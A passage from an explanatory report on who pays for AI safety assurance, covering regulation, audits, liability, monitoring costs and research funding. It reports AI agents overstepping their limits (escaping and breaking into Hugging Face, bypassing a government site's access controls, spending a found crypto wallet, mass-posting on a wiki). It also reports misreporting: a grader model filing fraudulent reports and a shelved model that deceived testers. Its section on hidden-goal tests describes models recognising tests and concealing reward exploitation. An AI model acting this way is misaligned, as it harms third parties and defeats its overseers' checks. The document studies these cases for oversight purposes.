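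New York's law, signed in December 2025 and due to take effect in January 2027, is similar. It shortens the deadline for reporting an incident to 72 hours and allows penalties of up to $3 million for repeated violations.

| Rules | Evidence required | Who produces it | Who checks it |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU, high-risk systems (from December 2027) | Risk file, tests, logs, technical documents | The provider | Usually the provider; an outside body for some systems; national authorities afterwards |
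| EU, most capable general-purpose models | Evaluations, attack tests, risk assessment, incident reports | The developer, with outside evaluators under the voluntary code | The Commission's AI Office |
| California | Published framework, report for each model, summaries of internal risk, incident reports | The developer | The attorney general, if a violation comes to light; the state emergency office receives the reports |
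| New York (from January 2027) | Published framework, incident reports | The developer | A new office in the state's financial regulator, and the attorney general |

In all four cases the developer writes most of the evidence. Only the European rules for high-risk systems require a provider to finish an assessment before selling, as aircraft certification does. Neither American law requires government approval before a release.

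### Does stronger evidence replace a costlier duty?

Airbus gained from proofs because DO-333 let it use them in place of expensive tests. A developer of AI would gain in the same way if some rule excused it from a duty in return for better evidence. There are a few provisions of this kind:

- In the EU, the provider of a system that identifies people by their features may assess the system itself if it follows the official standards in full. Otherwise an outside body must do it.
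- Under the EU's voluntary code, a developer that shows a new model to be about as safe as one already assessed may skip the outside evaluation.
- Texas has banned a short list of intentional misuses of AI since January 2026. A company has a defence if it finds its own violation through red-teaming or similar tests, or substantially follows a risk framework from the US standards institute, NIST.

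None of the three provisions mentions proof. The European provision on identification lets developers who follow a standard avoid a stricter check, which is almost the reverse of what DO-333 does. The provision in the code comes closer to DO-333, since it gives developers a reason to document a comparison carefully. The Texan defence rewards testing, but few companies fear a law against misuses they do not intend.

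Airbus spends more on verifying its software than on writing it, so permission to replace part of that work is very valuable. The American laws on frontier models require only documents and reports that a small team could write. Permission to skip them would save almost nothing, so g in the buyer's rule would be close to zero however generous the credit. Regulators therefore have to impose expensive requirements before an exemption from them can be worth much.

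The break-in suggests where one might be possible. Suppose a regulator required qualified people to watch every test in which a developer had switched off a model's safeguards, and this cost a company $10 million a year. If the regulator halved this requirement for tests in sandboxes with a machine-checked proof that no program inside could reach the internet, the proof would be worth $5 million a year to the company. The proof would cover ordinary software and network settings, for which engineers can write exact requirements. As with aircraft, the regulator would also have to decide which assumptions to accept, especially about flaws in the services the sandbox is allowed to use.

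### Independent verifiers and Anthropic's draft bill

Several proposals would create outside checkers with official status. Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark proposed regulatory markets, which Tomei and colleagues discuss. Private regulators would compete for AI companies' business, and the government would set the results those regulators must achieve. A 2025 California bill, Senate Bill 813, would have had the state approve private bodies to certify AI models. An early version would have let developers of certified models use the certificate as a defence in lawsuits over injury or property damage.

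That defence would have been valuable to the developer. If a company expected to pay $50 million a year in such claims, and the certificate halved that sum, the company would pay up to $25 million a year to get certified. Injured people would find it harder to win their claims. That is fair to them only if certification prevents enough injuries, but a lenient certifier would offer developers the same protection for less money. The bill did not pass in 2025.

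A similar dispute reached Congress in October 2026, when Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating there. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, safety advocates considered it weaker than the main bill already before Congress. They objected to three features:

- Evaluators would need no licence.
- The government could block a model only by convincing a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk.
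- The bill would override some state laws.

Anthropic replied that the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and that it would rewrite it.

Each feature affects what a developer would pay for. If anyone can be an evaluator, buyers and officials face Anderson's used-car problem and cannot easily tell a strict evaluator from an obliging one. If the government has to go to court to stop a release, developers do not need a good evaluation to release a model. And a federal law that overrides state duties without adding equally costly ones would leave even fewer costly requirements for stronger evidence to replace. There are also arguments for these features. A licensing office could be slow, might favour established evaluators and could block useful models on weak evidence, and a single federal rule would spare developers from preparing different documents for each state.

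### The case for governing AI through markets

Tomei and colleagues argue that insurance, audits, purchasing rules and investors' checks can make developers behave more responsibly, and that regulation should make more use of them. They do not claim that markets are enough. They start from a formula that investors use:

RAV = E(X) − λ × σ(X)

E(X) is the profit an investor expects from a project, σ(X) is how much that profit may vary, and λ is how much the investor dislikes the variation. Suppose a firm expects a profit of $10 million from an AI project, with a variation of $8 million, and λ is 0.5. The project is worth 10 − 0.5 × 8 = $6 million to the firm. An audit that halves the variation without changing the expected profit raises that value to $8 million, so the firm would pay up to $2 million for the audit.

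This explains well why firms pay for evidence about their own risks. Large customers can also make firms pay for such evidence through purchasing rules, as the US Department of Defense does with its cybersecurity requirements for contractors. Investors can too. After its 2010 oil spill, BP paid about $65 billion and its market value fell by 55%. Tomei and colleagues credit investor pressure with much of the reform that followed.

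But the formula counts only the firm's own profit, and Tomei and colleagues note that it leaves out externalities unless someone adds them. By this calculation, an audit that halves the danger to people outside the firm but does nothing for its profit is worth nothing to the firm. BP also reformed only after the spill, even though its own loss was enormous, and Boeing missed the fault in the 737 MAX despite having almost every reason to find it.

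### Auditors paid by the audited

If the developer chooses and pays the auditor, the auditor has a reason to be lenient. The economist Esther Duflo and her colleagues tested how much this matters in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. For a randomly chosen group of factories, the researchers assigned the auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a common fund and had other people repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the limit, and the factories then polluted less. The random choice of factories makes the finding strong, but it may carry over only partly to AI, since a second auditor can repeat a measurement of smoke much more easily than a judgement about whether a model is deceptive.

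Besides the problem of money, the developer controls what the auditor sees. After the break-in, OpenAI let two staff members of METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research examine the agents' behaviour. According to their *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), they worked on OpenAI's premises for six days in total and concentrated mostly on one week in July. OpenAI could redact the report, but the investigators wrote that, apart from the exceptions they noted, it had removed nothing important to their conclusions.

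The investigators did publish findings that were unwelcome to OpenAI, including that the agents had evaded automated security checks at both companies. So access on these terms can produce useful evidence, but it cannot show that nothing similar happened in the months the investigators did not examine. A state attorney general can demand records from those months, although Bonta's experience suggests that even a subpoena may not produce them quickly.

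### Losses too large to pay

Liability is weakest at preventing the largest disasters, because a defendant cannot pay more than it has. Suppose an AI company has $500 billion and its system could cause a disaster that costs $5 trillion. Even if a court took everything, the company would bear only 10% of the loss. Now suppose a safety measure costs $1 billion and lowers the chance of the disaster by 0.1 percentage points. The measure would save society $5 billion on average but save the company only $500 million, so the company would not buy it.

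Insurance does not remove this limit. The United States requires each nuclear reactor operator to buy about $500 million of cover. After a serious accident, all operators must also contribute to a shared fund, which brings the total to about $16 billion. Congress would have to decide who pays for anything beyond that. Tomei and colleagues suggest catastrophe bonds, whose investors receive interest in ordinary years and lose their money if a specified disaster occurs. They also mention that the triggering event may not match the losses. The CrowdStrike outage illustrates this difficulty, because a bond that pays when a cloud service is down for 12 hours pays nothing if the cloud keeps running while customers' computers crash.

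In 2024 the legal scholar Gabriel Weil proposed that courts should charge for such disasters before they happen. When an AI system causes a small harm that could have been much larger, the court would add punitive damages for the large risk that the developer took. Suppose reckless testing leads to 10,000 small incidents for every disaster that costs $1 trillion. If each incident cost the developer an extra $100 million, the payments would add up to the full cost of the disaster, and the developer would make them while it still had the money. Weil has in mind cases like a break-in that cost the victim relatively little but showed that hundreds of agents could escape together.

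A court would need an estimate of the 1 in 10,000, and nobody can measure it. American law also limits the size of the charge. In 2003 the Supreme Court indicated that punitive damages of more than nine times the actual harm will rarely be constitutional. If the victim lost $1 million, the court could add about $9 million, less than a tenth of the calculated sum.

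## AI assurance techniques without a commercial buyer

Courts, insurers and regulators create little demand for some AI assurance techniques, which either mainly protect people who will never be customers or test for a property that nobody can yet specify. A company gains by buying a technique when its share of the avoided loss, plus any credit or market access, exceeds the cost, or s × (p0 − p1) × L + g > C. For each of the six techniques here, at least one term on the left is close to zero or impossible to estimate. The rule therefore implies that hardly any company will buy them before the end of 2028. For each technique, there is also a sign that would show this prediction to be wrong.

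### A forecast from 2024

In September 2024, Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024), in *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, applied similar reasoning to research. They collected the papers on safe AI development that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI had published between January 2022 and July 2024. There were 80, and they put each one in the category that fitted best:

| Category | What the researchers do | Papers | Share |
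|---|---|---|---|
| Enhancing human feedback | Train models on people's judgements of their answers | 31 | 39% |
| Mechanistic interpretability | Translate a model's internal numbers into concepts people understand | 19 | 24% |
| Robustness | Keep a system working on unusual or hostile inputs | 10 | 13% |
| Safety evaluations | Test for dangerous abilities or tendencies | 9 | 11% |
| Power-seeking | Measure and reduce a model's tendency to acquire resources or influence | 3 | 4% |
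| Honest AI | Make a model report what it has learned | 3 | 4% |
| Safety by design | Look for kinds of AI that are easier to prove safe | 2 | 3% |
| Unlearning | Remove dangerous knowledge from a model | 2 | 3% |
| Model organisms | Train a model to misbehave so that they can study it | 1 | 1% |
| Multi-agent safety | Study what happens when AI systems interact | 0 | 0% |
| Control | Limit the damage from a model that works against its developer | 0 | 0% |

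Delaney and colleagues then asked what a company would gain from each kind of work in reputation, regulatory compliance and more useful products. In the buyer's rule, most of these gains belong in g. Human feedback does well on all of them, since it makes a chatbot less offensive and more helpful. Model organisms, multi-agent safety and safety by design had few or no papers, and companies had little reason to do more on them. Delaney and colleagues predicted that these three would progress slowly unless governments, charities or universities funded them. They expected companies to do somewhat more on control, honesty, power-seeking and unlearning.

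The count covers only published papers, and companies have good reasons to keep some work private, such as robustness research that can help attackers. A full check of the forecast would require repeating the count for the years since. Individual company publications from 2025 and 2026 can show that work in a category exists, but not how large its share is. Judged by those publications, the forecast was wrong about model organisms, half right about multi-agent safety, and has so far held for safety by design.

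### Tests for hidden goals

A developer may want to know whether a model pursues a hidden goal, but a capable model may recognise a test and behave well until it is over. Delaney and colleagues compare this with Volkswagen, whose cars emitted less in official tests than on the road.

Suppose a model misbehaves in 10% of the real situations that a test imitates, but recognises 95% of the tests and behaves well in those. Then only 0.5% of the tests show any misbehaviour, and a run of 300 tests has a 22% chance of showing none (0.995^300). If the model recognises 99.9% of the tests, that chance rises to 97%. If it never recognised a test, a clean run would be practically impossible. A buyer who doesn't know how often the model recognises tests cannot tell how much a clean result lowers the risk, and so cannot estimate p0 − p1.

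A company also has little reason to look for a harder test, because regulators and customers who cannot tell the difference give it the same credit for passing an easy one.

Researchers can measure how good a test is by planting a goal in a model and checking whether the test finds it, which is one use of model organisms. In an experiment Anthropic published in March 2025, researchers trained a model to exploit known errors in the automated scoring used in training, and to conceal this. Four teams then tried to identify the goal without being told what it was, and three succeeded. The team that failed had no access to the model's weights or training data, which a customer or an insurer would also lack.

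Delaney and colleagues expected companies to avoid such work because a deliberately deceptive model makes an alarming headline, and a company that has studied a danger is easier to sue for negligence afterwards. Yet companies have continued to do it. OpenAI reports that models it trained on incorrect answers began to misbehave more widely. It traced the misbehaviour to a feature inside the model, which a little further training could reverse. A developer could cause the same fault by accident with bad training data, so the study had an obvious use, and the forecast probably put g too low.

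A planted goal shows only whether a test finds goals of that kind, and a goal that arose unplanned in training might be hidden differently. CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* notes that some behaviour appears only after long use, and that future models may learn to leave things out of the written reasoning that testers read. That reasoning is still informative. In OpenAI's tests, its reasoning models struggled to control what they wrote there.

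Developers pay for tests that catch open misbehaviour, but the prediction is about tests strong enough to catch a model that hides it. The prediction will be wrong if, before the end of 2028, developers, insurers or large customers routinely pay outsiders for tests with a published success rate at finding goals deliberately planted in a model.

### Many agents with many owners

In May 2010, automated trading programs reacted to one another and helped cut the value of American shares by roughly a trillion dollars for a few minutes. This could have happened without a fault in any single program. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Scaling AI Safety for a Multi-Agent World* argues that checking individual models is not enough once agents with different owners act on the same systems.

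Here the buyer's share of the loss, s, is too small. Suppose 40 firms run trading agents that are each harmless alone but together cause a crash. The crash costs investors $400 million, including $1 million for each of the 40 firms. A $2 million study that would have prevented it is worth $400 million to investors as a whole but only $1 million to any one firm. A firm that paid for the study could also change no agent but its own, which would barely lower the chance of a crash. Courts are unlikely to correct this because, as Delaney and colleagues point out, it may be unclear whom to blame for a failure caused by several systems interacting.

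A company that runs all the agents itself is a natural buyer for research on how agents work together. OpenAI, for example, has a strong reason to study how its own agents worked together to break into Hugging Face. The Cooperative AI Foundation writes that most present-day cases are teams run by a single owner, so the cases with a natural buyer are also the more common ones.

Companies have begun to share the cost of the rest. In June, Google DeepMind's *Investing in multi-agent AI safety research* (2026) announced up to $10 million for outside researchers, together with two charitable funders, the Cooperative AI Foundation and the British agency ARIA. Grants go up to $300,000 or $1 million depending on the tier, according to the University at Albany's *Scaling AI Safety in Multi-Agent World*. Technion's *Scaling AI Safety for a Multi-Agent World* lists Google DeepMind's own paper, *Distributional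 AGI Safety*, as one inspiration for the call. Google DeepMind did take up the subject, a possibility the 2024 forecast had raised for it in particular, but it shared the funding with others.

The most likely commercial buyer for tests of how different firms' agents behave together is the operator of the platform where those agents interact, such as a stock exchange, payment network or online marketplace. A crash could drive away the operator's customers, so the operator would bear a larger share of the loss than any one trader. If several such operators buy these tests, the prediction that the tests will have no commercial buyer is wrong.

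### Systems that never leave the developer

Developers use new models internally for months before release, and some they never release. For a long time, evidence about these systems earned a company almost nothing, so g was close to zero. Customers did not see the evidence, and most legal duties begin when a model goes on the market. In the governance framework it published in May, OpenAI (2026) explains how its practices match the requirements of California and the EU, but adds that some of its internal practices go beyond the law. Part of the loss from an escape also fell on third parties such as Hugging Face.

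Outsiders also noticed some of the trouble first. On 4 September 2026, researchers led by the Nightingale Collective reported that OpenAI's agents had written about 17,000 posts on DSEwiki, an old wiki for German software developers that had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that OpenAI admitted the next day that it had not disclosed the episode. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says It Wants to Create a Standard* quotes the company as writing that it was "past time" to define standards for sharing such incidents.

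The first six reports under its new framework followed on 17 September, according to Forlini (2026), in *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue*. By 16 October there were 19 on OpenAI's disclosure page, and Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*, notes that most dated from May or June and had come to light only months later. They include these:

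- An internal model got around the access controls of a government website and downloaded 24 years of data on hospital beds. It wrote several times in its reasoning that this might not be ethical, then went ahead. The automated grader scoring its work marked some of the results as correct.
- On 26 June a model found the details of a cryptocurrency wallet in public and spent money from it to finish a task. It reasoned that the funds were "effectively abandoned". OpenAI discovered this in September.
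- On 6 October a model that OpenAI uses as a grader tried to upload fraudulent reports of what it had found.

The grader's mistakes in the hospital case matter beyond that case. Forlini quotes the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, who explains that when a grader misses a cheat, it rewards the cheat and makes it more likely next time.

OpenAI now accepts considerable delays and extra computing to prevent this, according to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). As of 18 August, the company had paused one kind of training for two weeks on the models it meant to release next, and its largest planned training run was still on hold. It now monitors every training run and evaluation in which a sufficiently capable model uses tools. Small detectors first read the model's internal activity at each step, then pass suspicious cases to larger models. OpenAI estimates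 that this monitoring takes about 20% as much computing power as the activity being monitored.

In a hypothetical example, a developer spends $1 billion a year on the computing it monitors, so monitoring costs $200 million. If a two-week stoppage costs the developer $400 million, monitoring pays for itself by preventing one stoppage every two years. Before the summer, a developer could believe that stoppages never happened. The break-in raised its estimate of p0, and the stoppage raised s, because the developer alone bears the cost of delay.

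The prediction that there would be no buyer is already wrong for developers' own monitoring, but it still holds for independent checks. OpenAI let outside investigators in for six days after the break-in, but it has not hired anyone to monitor it year-round. If a developer did so without a law or court order requiring it, the prediction would be wrong for independent checks too.

### Checking that the specification is the right one

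Engineers can test a specification by breaking the program on purpose. The bank's rule that no customer takes out more than their balance catches a withdrawal function that skips the balance check. But a function that rejects every request, or one that lets strangers withdraw, still satisfies the rule. Each broken program that passes points to a missing requirement. An engineer can also ask a solver whether any input meets a theorem's premises. That check would have caught the processor-instruction theorem that assumed the same value was both 0 and 1.

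Firms such as Runtime Verification sell this kind of scrutiny for single programs, and AWS's tool for checking chatbot answers writes test questions about its own rules. General methods are harder to sell, because a product described as "verified" attracts the same customers whether its specification is strong or weak, as Balancer's did until the theft. Language model behaviour presents a more basic obstacle. An engineer can list the ways a withdrawal might go wrong, but nobody has a comparable list for dishonesty, so there is no set of broken versions to test a definition against.

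Safety by design depends on solving this problem, and it is the area where Delaney and colleagues' 2024 forecast has held up best. They thought such research was too speculative and too far from current products to attract companies. The proofs that Anthropic and Google published in 2026 were about ordinary software. The best-known attempts to build AI systems that are safe by construction, including the Safeguarded AI programme, rely on public or charitable money. The prediction would fail if customers began to pay more for verified products that come with a report on which deliberately inserted faults the specification missed. A contract that bound a seller to a formal definition of a model's honesty would be even stronger evidence against it.

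### Replication and negative results

Suppose 20 teams each test a different filter against prompt injection, none of the filters works, and each test has a 5% chance of making a useless filter look good. The chance that at least one team gets a good result is 1 − 0.95^20, or 64%. If exactly one does, and teams publish only their successes, buyers read about one filter that seems to work and not about the 19 failures. Repeating the successful test would show that the filter doesn't work 19 times out of 20.

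Hardly anyone has a commercial reason to repeat an evaluation of a vendor's AI system. The vendor could only lose from a repeat. Another company could avoid a bad purchase by repeating the evaluation, but its competitors would learn the result for free once it was published. The value is spread across every buyer, so each buyer's share is tiny.

Delaney and colleagues' study shows the value of openness. The first version left out relevant papers because of a fault in their code. They corrected it within the month and published the code and the list of papers. For *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) then used that list to help build a much larger collection. It contains 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025, written at five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and six American universities.

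They used a language model to help identify 1,178 papers on safety and reliability, 383 from the companies (about 15% of their papers) and 795 from the universities (about 12%). They also searched titles and abstracts for words connected with high-stakes uses and failures, such as medicine, finance, misinformation and invented facts. Only 4% of the company papers and 6% of the university papers dealt with these subjects. The companies concentrated on training models to behave and on testing them before release.

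Strauss and colleagues blame commercial incentives, since a company that documents the harm its product does may damage its sales or help a plaintiff. That cannot be the whole explanation, because the universities sell no chatbots and did scarcely more. A simpler reason for the universities is that only the companies can see how people use their products. For instance, *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, January 2026) describes how OpenAI has reasoning models read users' reactions to find failures that nobody had thought to test for. Researchers outside OpenAI cannot repeat this without the conversations.

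OpenAI's incident reports come closest to a company publishing its own negative results, but OpenAI set up the framework for them only after outsiders had published one of the worst cases. The prediction is wrong if developers pay outsiders to repeat their published safety results and let them publish whatever they find, or if developers give researchers ongoing access to their usage records.

### Upkeep of shared proof tools

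Lean and Rocq, the systems that check most of the proofs AI has written about mathematics and software, are free. Somebody still has to answer bug reports, repair the kernel and keep old proofs working when the language changes. If an update broke one line in 10,000 of Anthropic's 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, that proof alone would need 1,300 repairs. AI can do much of this work, but people must decide which changes are worth making.

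Each user gains from the upkeep whether or not it pays, so s is small for any one of them, as with the compiler that 50 smart-contract projects shared. Unlike new proofs, maintenance also attracts no publicity or investors. Since 2023, many of Lean's main developers have worked for a non-profit, the Lean Focused Research Organization, which got most of its early money from charitable foundations. The verification startup &Truth hired one of those developers in 2026, which may have given Lean a commercial sponsor or taken away a maintainer.

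Microsoft set a precedent for a different outcome by paying for the solver Z3 on its own and letting others use it. An AI company that relies heavily enough on Lean could decide to do the same. The prediction is wrong if companies that use Lean or Rocq end up paying for most of the tools' maintenance.

### Conviction, recruitment and a cancelled release

Interpretability does not fit the buyer's rule well. Customers rarely see the work, and it had prevented no large loss by 2024, yet interpretability papers made up almost a quarter of those that Delaney and colleagues counted. They suggest that good interpretability research impresses the technical experts whom AI companies compete to hire, and that the large share may also reflect the history and values of Anthropic, which wrote most of the interpretability papers.

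Recruitment fits the rule as part of g. If a reputation for such research saved a company $100,000 on each of 200 hires, it would be worth $20 million a year. A buyer's belief that the work is right does not fit, because the rule counts only what the buyer gains. Delaney and colleagues left companies' values out of their analysis because they could not tell how values would affect the choice between categories, and because they expected profit to matter more as the stakes grew. Any of the six predictions could fail if someone with a budget funds the work only because they think it is right.

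Misbehaviour has also begun to cost money directly. OpenAI had planned to release the model GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026. According to Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, it was expected to be much better at working without human help than GPT-6 Astra, released only weeks earlier. On 28 September the company confirmed that it would not release the model. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the model had shown high levels of deception and had gone beyond what people asked of it without checking back, according to Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model*.

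So OpenAI cancelled a product because of a test of the model's behaviour, rather than its abilities. The rule can explain this, because an agent that lies about its work or exceeds its instructions is a defective product for the paying customer, and OpenAI would have borne much of the loss in refunds and lost trust. OpenAI could also bear the cancellation, because customers still had GPT-6 Astra, and it released GPT-6.2 Astra in November. But the decision came two months after the break-in, while state attorneys general were collecting evidence against the company, so fear of the courts may have mattered as much as fear of losing customers.

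The case provides little evidence about hidden goals, because OpenAI's testers caught this model through deception they could see. A model that deceived them more successfully would have gone on sale in October.

### Would the companies do it anyway?

The events of 2026 have strengthened an argument against outsiders paying for companies' safety work. If companies buy protection until it stops paying for itself, work funded by outsiders may only replace what the companies would have bought.

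Suppose a developer faces a 10% chance each year of an incident that would cost it $1 billion. Monitoring costs $30 million a year and halves that chance, saving an expected $50 million, so the developer buys it. If a charity had already paid for a free tool that cut the chance to 5%, monitoring would save only $25 million, and the developer would not buy it. The chance is 5% in both cases, so the charity has in effect given the developer $30 million a year.

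A second version is that preventing small incidents may also delay action by companies and governments, because visible incidents persuade them to act. OpenAI's behaviour fits this. Despite earlier internal warnings, it paused training and extended its monitoring only after the break-in became public.

The argument has several limits, and its supporters accept some of them. Funding can replace only work that companies would otherwise buy. Nobody was about to buy safety by design or research on how to verify international AI treaties, so funding them replaces nothing. The effect also depends on how much the funded work lowers the risk. In the example, a charity's tool that lowered the chance from 10% to 9% would leave monitoring worth $45 million, so the developer would still buy it, and the two together would lower the chance to 4.5%.

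Warnings are useful only if somebody sees them. OpenAI took months to find several of its own incidents, and outsiders revealed the one on the wiki. Paying people to look for incidents and publish them therefore produces more warnings. Each warning also harms someone, and waiting for warnings assumes that people can recover from the first really serious failure. The history of software gives little reason to expect that a warning will bring the right response. Companies had decades of warnings about memory errors before most of them changed programming languages.

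This argument rests on one company's reaction to the events of one summer, and nobody has measured how much of the outside work companies would have done themselves. It is still useful to funders because it helps them identify work that, under the buyer's rule, has no buyer.

### Who pays instead

Governments and charities paid for the early theorem provers, and they are paying for much of this work too.

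| Funder | Announced | Sum | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute and partners, the Alignment Project | July 2025, enlarged in early 2026 | £15 million, later £27 million | Research on making AI act as people intend |
| Google DeepMind, Schmidt Sciences, ARIA and others | June 2026 | Up to $10 million | Safety of interacting agents |
| Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic organisation | July 2026 | $160 million, of which $52 million is conditional | Resolution, a non-profit for alignment research |
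| British government | October 2026 | About £600 million | Mostly defence against health and security threats from AI |

The Alignment Project began a week after the White House called for similar funding, according to Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project*. In the UK government's launch statement, Geoffrey Irving, UK AISI's chief scientist, called the field "under-resourced". Demand for the grants supports his view. UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports more than 800 applications from 42 countries for 60 grants, so about one applicant in 13 succeeded. The project's partners include public bodies in Canada and Australia.

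Several grants funded work that the buyer's rule would leave unfunded. LawZero, Bengio's non-profit, is building a system in which one component proposes hypotheses and another checks them, communicating in ordinary language so that people can follow. Two Stanford researchers are testing a training method that should make it easier to predict what kind of model it will produce. The economists Dirk Bergemann and Stephen Morris are studying what rules and incentives should apply to AI systems in use.

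AI companies are among the donors. OpenAI has committed $7.5 million, about a fifth of the total, because no single organisation can make advanced AI safe and some ideas are better pursued outside the leading labs, according to its *Advancing independent research on AI alignment*. Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon's cloud division also contribute. Their donations could give the companies influence over their critics, but outside reviewers assess the proposals and the money comes from a common pool, similar to the one that paid pollution auditors in Gujarat.

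Coefficient Giving's $160M grant to Resolution is more than four times as large as the whole Alignment Project. Resolution aims to do rigorous alignment research on closer to an equal footing with the leading labs, according to its *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*. If that fails, it wants to find evidence of why alignment is hard, so a negative result would still be useful. A small part of the grant is for other people's research and for shared infrastructure that Resolution depends on. Pirate Wires' *Resolution Lands $160M Commitment* (2026) reports that the head of Coefficient Giving called it the organisation's biggest grant for technical AI safety.

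Such funding can easily stop. Coefficient Giving is Resolution's only funder so far, though Resolution hopes to find others. UK AISI promised another round of the Alignment Project for the summer of 2026, but *The Alignment Project* now says that a similar programme is unlikely that year, although other academic grants should follow.

Governments also choose among risks. Reuters' *UK government sets out $800 million of AI security funding* (2026) reports that the largest part of the October package goes to biosecurity, including £100 million for a laboratory that will use AI to detect biological threats and £65 million for countermeasures against pathogens. The laboratory will receive nearly four times as much as all 60 alignment projects. OpenAI and Anthropic will contribute credits worth up to £200 million for using their models.
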